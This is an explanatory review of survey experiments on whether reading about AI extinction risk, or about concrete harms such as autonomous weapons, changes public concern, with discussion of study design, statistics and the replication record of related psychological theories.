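# Does reading about AI extinction risk change public concern, and do concrete harms such as autonomous weapons shift it?

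## What do these experiments measure, and how?

Some leading scientists and company heads warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. Social scientists have begun to measure how that warning affects people, mostly through online surveys in which some participants read about extinction and others do not. Other research concerns concrete harms, meaning harms that have happened or that anyone can easily picture, such as losing a job. One example is an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human decision. Researchers need a separate experiment to test whether thinking about such a weapon makes people more or less worried about extinction.

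An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked a lecture audience at Harvard for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Answers to this question cover more than extinction, because someone who expects people to survive as powerless dependants of machines should count that outcome too.

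Pollsters often use a different sentence, the 2023 extinction statement. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence makes two claims, that the risk deserves attention and that it belongs alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A person can accept one and reject the other. Rethink Priorities asked people to explain their answers for *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Among those who disagreed, 36% said that other problems mattered more, while 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

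Extinction caused by AI is hard to picture because it has no precedent and, unlike an air strike or a round of layoffs, no victims whom a reporter could interview. About a fifth of the people who disagreed with the statement told Rethink Priorities that AI was not a threat yet. One recalled writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed. Another said they could not get the phone assistant Siri to take down a text message.

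People also disagree about how AI might cause a catastrophe. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, an account of a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna describes two rough routes, misuse by bad actors and loss of human control over AI. Her examples of misuse include lethal autonomous weapons, so concrete and existential harms are less distinct than the labels suggest.

### Information, framing and priming

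An information treatment is a text, set of headlines, image or video that an experimenter gives to some participants to see whether their answers change. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) surveys how economists use these treatments. In a typical experiment, people guess where they stand in the income distribution, and the researcher then tells some of them the true figure. Researchers can't do this for AI extinction because nobody knows the true probability. They instead present expert opinions, arguments and news stories, and can tell whether answers changed but not whether they became more accurate.

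A framing experiment randomly assigns people to different presentations of an issue and compares their answers. In the strict sense, only the presentation differs and the facts stay the same, as when a surgeon quotes a 90% survival rate to one patient and a 10% death rate to another. In *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007) criticize the many studies that apply the word to any two messages with different content, which makes it cover nearly all persuasion. Most AI experiments would not meet the strict definition, because they compare messages about different things, such as an article about extinction and one about biased hiring software. Here, "extinction framing" means presenting AI as a possible cause of human extinction, as opposed to job loss, bias or other harms. If it changes answers, the cause could be a new fact, an argument or simply the mention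 of everyone dying.

Priming means bringing one subject to mind before asking about another, to see whether the answer changes. Researchers in political communication use the term for a fairly modest idea, that news coverage makes some considerations easier to recall and people then rely on them when they judge a leader or a policy. After a week of stories about military drones, voters might rate a president partly on drones. Psychologists have also used the term for a much bolder claim, that a faint cue can change behaviour without a person noticing, for instance that words about old age make people walk more slowly. Other laboratories failed to reproduce several famous findings of that sort, but those failures do not cast doubt on the modest version, in which participants know what they have just read.

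Priming complicates experiments on the effects of information, because a person who has read about AI extinction has both learned something and just spent time thinking about AI. Haaland and colleagues list ways to separate the two effects: ask everybody about the subject beforehand, ask again weeks later when the effect of a mere reminder should have faded, or give the comparison group something else to read on the same subject. In Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, one group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about existential threats. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. A difference between the extinction readers and the control group could come from the information or from priming. Priming is much less of a problem when the extinction readers are compared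 with the people who read about benefits, since both groups had just been thinking about AI.

Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind, or how high it ranks among the problems people name. Spillover is a rise in concern about one risk caused by thinking about a different one. Economists call a similar effect cross-learning. Haaland and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who received information about inflation also revised their expectations of economic growth.

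Displacement occurs when attention to one risk lowers concern about another. Critics of extinction talk fear that this happens in politics. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks their argument into steps, in which talk of extinction shifts political focus to the future, and that focus leads to neglect of present harms. A survey experiment can only look for displacement in individuals. Funding and regulators' attention could shift even if no respondent's concerns changed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes this gap in connection with Hoes and Gilardi's work.

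### "Concern" is at least six different things

Headlines about this research tend to use one word, such as "fear" or "concern", for answers to quite different questions.

| Outcome | What the researcher asks |
|---|---|
| Perceived likelihood | How probable is it, often within a set number of years? |
| Perceived severity | How bad would it be if it happened? |
| Worry | How afraid or concerned are you? |
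| Priority among issues | Where does it rank beside other problems? |
| Policy support | Would you back a regulator, a pause or a ban? |
| Action | Will you sign, donate or write to a politician, and did you? |

People can easily rate one risk as less likely than another but more severe. GovAI's *Appendix C*, part of a 2019 report on a 2018 survey of Americans, gives average ratings for 15 global risks. Respondents thought harm from weapons of mass destruction was less likely than cyber attacks (49% versus 68%) but expected it to do more damage (3.04 versus 2.85 on the impact scale).

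Hoes and Gilardi's first study used a single item that asked how likely people thought it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, a given outcome. They came to suspect that the item mixed likelihood with impact, so they asked about each separately in later studies. Participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones but roughly equal in impact. The University of Zurich's press release on the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, summarized this as "we fear for our jobs more than we fear for our survival", although participants had rated likelihood and impact, not fear. The paper's own abstract also describes respondents as "more concerned" with immediate risks.

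A text can change one of these outcomes and barely affect the others. The clearest demonstration comes from outside AI research. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) recruited about 4,000 Americans and showed half of them personalised facts about income inequality, including what their household would have earned if everyone had shared equally in growth since 1980. The facts raised the share who called inequality a very serious problem by more than 35%, but barely changed support for higher top tax rates, a higher minimum wage and food stamps.

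The one exception was the estate tax. Support for raising it more than doubled once people learned how few estates pay it, and the effect was still there a month later. Kuziemko and colleagues attribute the weak results on other policies partly to distrust of government and partly to people's failure to connect the problem with the policies meant to address it. The same treatment had a large effect on how serious people thought inequality was and almost none on their views on food stamps, so a study that asked only one of these questions would have given a misleading picture of the effect.

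Telling a researcher that one would sign a petition takes less effort than signing it, and Hoes and Gilardi recorded the two separately. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested positive and negative messages about AI's effect on the environment, and also measured beliefs, policy preferences and behavioural intentions separately.

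### Why the comparison group matters

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign texts to participants at random, so the groups start out alike on average in age, politics and how much they already fear AI. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that researchers can therefore treat a later difference between the groups as the effect of the text plus random noise.

A pre-post design asks the same people the same question before and after a treatment, often with no comparison group. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks, describes one in its *Paper Summary*. It asked 500 American and Dutch participants for the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, showed them a news article or video, and asked again. The average answer rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

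The study cannot show how much of that rise would have happened without the article, because everyone who answered twice read or watched something in between. Haaland and colleagues note that people do change their answers when asked again, because they have thought harder or because they mistyped the first time. This problem is worse for one of the Observatory's measures. Participants listed the events that might cause extinction, and the researchers counted the treatment as effective for anyone who moved AI up the list, but grouped a move down with no change. Some people will reorder such a list for no reason, so this count would be above zero even if the articles had no effect.

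Answers can also change because participants guess what the researcher wants, which is called a demand effect. Participants can easily guess this in a pre-post study, where they answer a question about extinction, receive a warning about it, and then answer the same question again. Kestin and Soares, who surveyed their Harvard audience before and after a talk by Soares, concede that people may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk. Their polling was anonymous, which helps somewhat, but it cannot show how the same audience would have answered after a talk on another subject.

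Random assignment makes it harder for participants to give the answers they think the researchers want, because each participant sees only one version and would have to work out what the others saw. People who read the alarming article may still try, so demand effects remain possible. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for these effects by repeating five political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and telling some of them what the researchers hoped to find. On average, the results did not change, even when respondents could earn extra money for confirming the hypothesis. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects*, review the wider evidence and also judge the likely impact to be limited.

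*Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a blog post, relays a suggestion from a researcher named Sood that participants may fail to please the experimenter because they are hardly reading. If so, they may be ignoring the article as well. Haaland and colleagues add that demand effects probably vary by topic and may be larger on sensitive ones. The evidence against demand effects is reassuring for ordinary randomised surveys, but it does not extend to before-and-after studies with no control group.

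Asking the same question before and after a treatment can improve an experiment. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports six experiments on three samples, 13,163 people in all, that randomly varied whether participants answered the key question beforehand. Asking it beforehand shrank the measured effects slightly but made the estimates much more precise. The best design therefore often assigns participants to groups at random and asks the question both before and after.

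### Reading the numbers

The following example uses invented numbers. Eight hundred people rate how worried they are about AI causing human extinction, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Before answering, 400 of them, chosen at random, read an article about that risk. The other 400, the control group, read nothing. The control group averages 3.10 and the article group 3.32. In both groups the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average, is 1.10.

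The difference in means is 0.22 of a point. Dividing it by the standard deviation gives the standardised effect size:

0.22 ÷ 1.10 = 0.20

An effect of 0.20 standard deviations is small. It is equivalent to 22 out of every 100 readers moving up one step on the scale while the rest do not move.

The next step is to ask how far chance could have produced the gap. The standard error, the typical size of the random wobble in the difference, is

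1.10 × √(1/400 + 1/400) ≈ 0.078

and the 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.07 to 0.37. Across many repetitions of the study, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true difference. This one excludes zero. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the article had no effect, is about 0.005, well under the customary cut-off of 0.05.

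Jordan and colleagues report that a study that surveys respondents only after the treatment needs around 1,000 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20. A study that also surveys them beforehand needs about 200 to 600.

Suppose worry was one of twenty outcomes in the invented survey. With a cut-off of 0.05, twenty tests of an article that has no effect will produce one false alarm on average, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The 0.005 becomes roughly 0.09, which is above the cut-off, and the matching confidence interval widens to between −0.02 and 0.46. The best estimate is still 0.22, but the interval now includes zero. Bonferroni is strict, particularly when the outcomes overlap, and researchers can reduce the correction they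 need by naming one main outcome before they collect any data.

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across three studies and corrected for testing that many. In the third study, extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, with a p-value of 0.04 before correction and 0.25 after. On a five-point scale, the rise was 0.25 points, with a corrected p-value of 0.01. The second rise is larger relative to its scale. A ten-point scale has nine steps from end to end and a five-point scale has four, so the 0.31-point rise covers about 3% of its scale and the 0.25-point rise about 6%.

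## Why might an abstract danger leave people unmoved?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that public searches for "AI extinction" have stayed extremely low, although newspapers have covered warnings about it widely since 2023. They say this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They recommend talking about jobs and children instead. Other psychologists would add that people judge risks by the examples they can recall, their feelings and how far away a danger seems.

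All these explanations come from experiments on topics other than AI, including lists of names, food preservatives and toothache. Some of those experiments have replicated much better than others.

### Examples and feelings

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this shortcut the availability heuristic in 1973. In one experiment, they played people a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people asked which sex appeared more often, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names. Other researchers have reproduced this result. Tversky and Kahneman also found that people wrongly think more words start with K than have K as their third letter, but this finding has held up less well in tests with other letters.

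Availability seems to explain why people would rate human extinction from AI as unlikely, since nobody can recall a case of it. But many people can recall *The Terminator*, and if ease of imagining were all that mattered, decades of killer-robot films should have left people very worried. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that films help audiences picture a loss of control but think they also make the idea look like fantasy. That may be right, though it adds to the theory the assumption that people discount examples they know to be fiction.

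George Loewenstein and colleagues argued in 2001 that people's emotional reactions to a risk can differ from their estimate of its probability, which they called "risk as feelings". Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed the affect heuristic, in which people judge how risky a technology is by how they feel about it. Finucane and colleagues (2000) tested this by giving people information about only the risks or only the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. People who learned that a technology was riskier also came to think it less useful, although they had read nothing about its benefits.

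Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and found the same pattern, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier. They point out that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the pattern. People might instead reason that a useful technology is probably well run. Still, the result is among the more reliable ones in this field, and it suggests that a frightening text about AI should also make people think AI is less beneficial.

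Another claim about feelings, that the odds hardly matter once an outcome is frightening, has held up less well. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked people what they would pay to avoid a 1% or a 99% chance of something unpleasant. The median answers were $1 and $18 for a $20 penalty, compared with $7 and $10 for a painful but harmless electric shock. Dozens of laboratories in a project called Many Labs 2 later repeated a companion experiment, in which people chose between cash and a kiss from a film star, and did not find the predicted pattern.

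Feelings also respond weakly to the number of victims. In the best-known demonstration, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 when the nets would save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Later surveys have often found that people would pay more to prevent larger losses, though seldom in proportion, and that they respond more to size when they can compare several sizes.

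If the same holds for human deaths, extinction may feel hardly worse than a disaster that kills thousands. Consistent with this, participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated the impact of existential and immediate AI risks as roughly equal. But a rating scale has a maximum, so someone who has already given job losses a high score can't rate extinction much higher.

### Distance

Extinction also seems far away, because most people think of it as unlikely and as something for the future. Construal level theory, which Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed in the 1990s, holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time, space, social relation or likelihood. For example, people think of a wedding next year as a celebration of love, but the day before it they think about what to wear. Communicators have concluded that people will take a danger seriously only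 if it feels near.

*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested the theory's starting point in 78 laboratories with 11,775 people. Participants imagined actions that were near or distant in one of the four ways and chose between two descriptions of each action. For instance, locking a door can be described as "putting a key in the lock" or, more abstractly, as "securing the house".

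For distance in time, the original experiment found a difference of 0.92 standard deviations, while the new one found 0.08. For distance in space, the original difference was 0.55 and the new one was 0.04. For unlikely events, the case closest to extinction, the new difference was 0.03, with a confidence interval that included zero. For socially distant people, it was 0.27 in the opposite direction to the one predicted. That result came from a flaw in the questionnaire, whose abstract answers also sound nicer, and it disappeared when the researchers accounted for this.

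It would take about 4,900 people to detect an effect of 0.08 reliably. The median earlier experiment had 70.

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* defends the theory, objecting that many participants were inattentive, that some translations changed the meaning of the materials and that the distances were confusing or weak. It also reports its own new replication, which found an effect of time. In partial answer to the objection about attention, Calderon and colleagues report that excluding the 17% of participants who failed a comprehension question barely changed the estimates. The objection about weak distances is harder to settle. People rated the distant versions as much more distant, by one to two standard deviations, but each person rated a kind of distance that they had not been assigned in the main experiment. The theory's defenders say that these ratings therefore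 did not check the actual manipulations.

A separate project casts further doubt on the theory. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, reports replications of 20 randomly selected published studies, using samples two and a half times the original size. Nineteen of the 20 replications failed.

Distance may still affect concern despite these findings. Calderon and colleagues measured whether it makes people think abstractly, not whether it changes their attitudes or behaviour. People may well care less about a remote danger simply because they expect to be dead by then, or expect someone else to have dealt with it. But the proposed mechanism, in which distance makes a danger abstract and abstraction then changes how people respond, has lost most of its support.

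### Self-reference and exponential growth

The self-reference effect is a finding about memory. In 1977 Timothy Rogers and colleagues showed people adjectives and asked a question about each, such as whether it was in large type, whether it rhymed with another word or whether it described them. People later remembered a word best when they had been asked whether it described them. Psychologists have reproduced this result many times.

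Trippenbach and colleagues use this finding about memory for adjectives to argue that people cannot engage with AI takeover because it resembles nothing in their lives. That conclusion goes well beyond the finding, since a person can remember a fact about themselves without worrying about it, and can worry about their grandchildren's world without having seen it. They also have to explain the effect of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they credit with moving public opinion. They say that millions of viewers had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is plausible, but it means that an event can count as personally relevant without having happened, so long as people have seen something like it.

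The evidence that people underestimate exponential growth is also solid for the kind of task studied. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) showed people the first few numbers of a rapidly growing series and asked them to continue it by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the right answer, and explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

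Some AI scenarios depend on this kind of growth, with AI systems building better AI systems ever faster. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that readers find such scenarios unrealistic because they cannot intuitively grasp the growth. If the growth does continue, the bias could make people expect dangerous AI later than they should. The bias is less relevant to other routes to extinction, such as someone using AI to design a pathogen, and it cannot explain why a person who believes extinction is likely would remain unmoved.

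### Thoughts of death

Terror management theory is the most dramatic of these explanations and has the most contested evidence. Its proponents hold that awareness of death causes deep anxiety, which people suppress by clinging to the values of their culture. In the standard experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about dental pain. Everyone then rates two essays, one praising their country and one criticising it. If the theory is right, those who wrote about death should favour the patriotic essay more strongly.

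Hundreds of experiments seemed to confirm this, and a 2010 review put the average effect at 0.82 standard deviations, which is very large. But Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022), in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, tested 101 Norwegian students and then 784 Americans, and found no effect in either group. Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Many Labs 4*, collected data from 2,220 people in 21 laboratories, some of which followed advice from the original researchers, and could not reproduce a classic result under any conditions. The pooled difference was 0.07 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

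One part of the theory did hold up in a large test. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had 3,447 students in 11 countries write about death or dental pain and then fill in incomplete words, such as COFF_ _, which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Six of the words had a possible death-related answer. Students who had written about death gave 0.17 more of these answers on average than those who had written about dental pain, so the exercise did make them think of death slightly more.

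The timing did not fit the theory well, however. Many of its proponents believe that people first push away thoughts of death, which then return after a delay. Rife and colleagues found the most death-related words immediately after the writing task and fewer after a pause.

Reviewers disagree about whether any effect remains. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), which covers more than 600 studies, concludes that some effects are real but that many individual findings may be spurious. It recommends planning new studies around a correlation of 0.18, or about 0.37 standard deviations, which is less than half the 2010 figure. *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a blog post from Replication Index, finds no sign of an effect in the predicted direction. After correcting for the tendency to publish only successful results, it puts the typical effect between −0.20 and −0.03 standard deviations.

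Trippenbach and colleagues cite the theory, without discussing its failed replications, to explain why most people would dismiss a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". The theory's experiments asked people to contemplate their own deaths and mostly measured their loyalty to their country, so even if the effect were large, it is unclear how it would affect opinions about AI. Someone who clings harder to familiar values after reading about extinction might dismiss the warning, or might turn against the companies building AI.

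### Is there a limited stock of worry?

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis in the 1990s. According to it, people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new fear displaces an old one. The hypothesis is the main theoretical reason to expect this displacement. Early evidence came largely from studies of environmental concern. Concern about climate change fell in Britain and the United States around the recession that began in 2008, and Argentine farmers who grew more worried about the climate grew less worried about politics.

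The pandemic offered a much bigger test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Ratings of how serious climate change is did not change significantly on three of the four measures. The fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. More people named climate change than COVID-19 as the bigger threat to the world (55% to 33%). But climate change did get less attention on Twitter, where the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half.

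In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) also found that as people in the United States, Italy and China paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change but did not worry about it less. If anything, worry about the two rose together. Sisco and colleagues suggest that people's attention may be limited even if their worry is not.

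One weakness of these studies is that they had no comparison group, since everyone lived through the pandemic. Climate strikes and Australian wildfires also made news between Evensen's two surveys and could have offset a fall in climate concern. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, review other studies with conflicting results. One found a small drop in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic, and another found a rise across several European countries. They also describe two survey experiments that are closer to the question about AI. In one, mentioning COVID-19 or Russian military aggression lowered Europeans' support for climate policies compared with a message about climate alone. In the other, the war in Ukraine did not reduce Germans' willingness to support climate action.

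Błaszczyk and Dyczek surveyed 2,014 Ukrainians by telephone in autumn 2023. Among people who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried about climate-related weather, compared with 44% of those who reported a relatively low impact. The gap remained after adjustment for age, sex and region. This is the opposite of displacement, and the researchers argue that a severe crisis can make people more alert to other dangers.

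Another possible explanation is that anxious people give high answers to both questions. The climate question was also about bad weather that respondents might personally suffer within three years, which is much more concrete than extinction.

### What should a concrete harm do to answers about extinction?

These theories suggest different results if someone reads about a drone that picks its own target and then answers questions about AI wiping out humanity.

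| Prediction | Why it might happen | Expected answers about AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover | The drone makes dangerous AI easier to imagine, or the story leaves a bad feeling | Likelihood and worry rise |
| Displacement | The drone uses up a limited stock of worry | Worry falls, likelihood stays the same |
| Contrast | Extinction looks fanciful beside a real weapon | Likelihood falls, and worry may follow |
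| No effect | People treat the two dangers as separate, or have already made up their minds | Nothing changes |

Availability, the tendency to judge events as more likely when examples come easily to mind, gives the clearest reason to expect that concern about autonomous weapons could spill over to extinction. The effect depends on what people take an autonomous drone to be an example of. The drone makes extinction seem more plausible to people who see it as AI that kills, but not to people who see it as a new weapon.

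Feelings could cause spillover even without that link. In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky reported that people who read a news story about a single death gave higher estimates for many other dangers, whether or not they were related to that death. If a drone story works this way, it should raise estimates for floods as well as for AI. Going by Finucane's experiment, it should also make AI seem less beneficial.

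Distance could lead to spillover, if a weapon already in use makes the whole subject of AI feel closer, or to contrast, if it makes extinction seem even more remote by comparison. The failed replications give little reason to expect a large effect in either direction. Self-reference suggests that a battlefield drone would have little effect on most readers in peaceful countries and that a story about losing one's job would have more, but it doesn't imply that either would change views on extinction. A single drone also doesn't show how fast AI is improving, so the bias about exponential growth suggests no effect. Terror management theory makes no clear prediction here, because the drone and the extinction question both bring death to mind.

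Spillover raises the perceived likelihood of extinction, while contrast lowers it. Spillover and displacement also predict opposite changes in worry about extinction, but they can coexist if displacement affects only attention, as it seems to have done during the pandemic. A reader might then worry more about extinction but spend their time reading about drones.

An experiment could distinguish between the predictions by randomly assigning people to read about an autonomous weapon, an ordinary weapon that a soldier aims, or a harmless use of AI, or to read nothing. Everyone would then rate how likely human extinction from AI is and how much it worries them, and do the same for an unrelated danger such as a flood.

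- If only the autonomous weapon raises the ratings for extinction, the example has made AI danger easier to imagine.
- If both weapons raise them, and the flood ratings rise too, the cause is probably a bad mood.
- If worry about extinction and floods falls while the likelihood ratings stay put, that points to a limited stock of worry.
- If only the perceived likelihood of AI extinction falls, and only after the autonomous weapon, contrast is the best explanation.

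The researchers would need to ask people to rate each danger separately rather than rank them. In a ranking, if drones move up, something else must move down, even if nobody has become less worried about it.

"No effect" is the hardest result to establish because ruling out small effects takes a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 1,570 people in each of the two groups they compare. The average effect could also be zero because spillover in some readers cancels out contrast in others. Asking everyone the extinction questions before and after the reading would help detect this. If opposite effects were cancelling out, answers would shift more in both directions among people who read about the drone than among those who read nothing.

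## Does reading news about AI extinction raise concern, and does it crowd out other worries?

Within weeks of the 2023 extinction statement, *Nature* ran an editorial arguing that talk of an AI doomsday suits technology companies and distracts from the harms AI is already causing. Other critics made similar arguments that year. Jecker (2024) similarly warned bioethicists that the headline-grabbing danger of extinction diverts attention from questions like how to share AI's risks and benefits fairly.

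The distraction hypothesis, that news about AI extinction crowds out other worries, could be about readers or institutions. A reader who has just seen a story about extinction might care less about biased software or lost jobs. Legislators, regulators and charitable foundations might neglect those problems, whatever the public thinks of them.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether headlines about AI extinction crowd out readers' other worries. Reading the headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

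### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part more than once. In each study, people read five headlines about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, or read nothing.

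Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and asked ChatGPT to rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone or political slant. Otherwise the extinction stories might have sounded like a tabloid and the stories about bias like a policy report, making it impossible to tell whether subject or style affected readers. But participants probably read calmer and more uniform stories than they would have found online. They also read five in a row on one subject, which is more than most people read when they glance at the news.

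Study 1 asked how capable AI is of causing various problems. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed likelihood with impact. Someone who thinks AI could wipe out humanity but almost certainly won't has no obvious way to answer it. Study 2 asked how likely each outcome was within the next ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 included all three measures, with capability on both a five-point and a ten-point scale.

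The table shows the effects of the extinction headlines. The p-values are the corrected ones.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
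| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The clearest result is the rise in AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm. Study 3's figure on the five-point scale was close to Study 1's, though it came four months later and from different people. That agreement is more reassuring than any single p-value.

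But Hoes and Gilardi distrusted the capability measure, and it is the only one for which the article's main text reports an effect on existential risk. The main text gives no figure for whether the headlines made people think extinction was more likely within ten years. The experiments therefore show that readers came to see AI as more able to cause a catastrophe, but it is less clear whether they also came to expect one.

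Six of the seven effects on concern about immediate harms are increases, so reading about extinction seems to raise that concern rather than crowd it out. However, only the increase in Study 1 remains statistically significant after correction, and four of the seven results come from a single study, so they are not independent. Priming could also explain some of the increase, because the control group had not just read about AI.

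The exception is Study 2, where the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42. Their perceived likelihood, if anything, rose. One possible explanation is that, compared with the end of humanity, a biased hiring program seems less serious but just as probable as before. The fall did not appear in Study 3. Half the participants in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so the effect might exist only in Britain, but the article gives no separate results for the two countries. The fall may also have been due to chance.

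### How much displacement could the experiments have missed?

The paper's title states that extinction narratives "do not distract" from immediate harms, but the text reports only that there is no consistent evidence that they do. Some readers have accepted the stronger version. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the study, says the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

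The strict correction for 69 hypotheses makes the main conclusion, that there is no effect, easier to reach. Before correction, the fall of 0.42 had a p-value below 0.005. Researchers who had planned only that one test would have reported that extinction headlines make immediate harms seem less important.

Study 3 is better evidence against displacement than the correction, because it repeated the test on more people. Its published p-values imply a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.2 to 0.4 for the effect on the impact of immediate harms, and −0.2 to 0.3 for the effect on their likelihood. A fall of much more than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale is therefore unlikely, at least among Americans on Prolific, but a smaller fall remains possible. The simple average of the two impact results is a drop of about 0.15 points, which is too small for these samples to distinguish from zero.

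By 2024 most participants had lived through a year of news about AI and extinction. If that coverage had already displaced other worries, it would have done so in the control group too, and comparing the groups would not reveal it. The experiments measured the effect of five more headlines within minutes, so they can't show what happens after months of coverage or whether the rise in perceived capability lasted until the next day.

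The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology but did not represent either country's population. People who take paid online surveys probably know more about AI than average, and having already heard the warnings could have made them less likely to change their views.

Rating scales also let people report high concern about every risk without choosing between them. A reader can rate both extinction and misinformation nine out of ten, even though reading about one leaves less time to read about the other. Hoes and Gilardi collected some measures that force a choice or have consequences, including a ranking of risks and a petition for responsible AI development. They also asked how important people found other societal issues, which could show whether AI extinction crowds out worries unrelated to AI. The main article focuses on capability, likelihood and impact and gives no results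 for these other measures.

Attention can shift while worry stays the same, as seems to have happened with climate change during the pandemic. An experiment that measured only ratings of worry would not detect such a shift.

### What happens when people read a whole article?

In May 2024, American researchers tested texts longer than five headlines with lead texts, which take a minute or two to read. They surveyed 3,165 people from an online panel matched to the US census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group also read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, and another read one of similar length on its risks. The control group read only the definition.

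The two articles covered the same subjects, including jobs, health care, public safety and education. On education, one promised personalised teaching, while the other warned that students might stop learning to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how good or bad AI would be for each area of life.

The article on risks lowered these ratings by 0.80 points on average, and the article on benefits raised them by 0.40. When asked whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, readers of the risks article moved 0.67 points towards risks, and readers of the benefits article moved 0.24 towards benefits. The paper reports the same two numbers for support for developing AI further. That may be a copying error, so the size of the effect on support is uncertain.

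Only the negative article changed views on regulation, raising support for federal rules by 0.21 points. It also raised agreement that scientists should understand all the possible problems before releasing more AI applications, by 0.31 points, and reduced confidence that science in general can solve problems without creating new ones, by 0.22 points.

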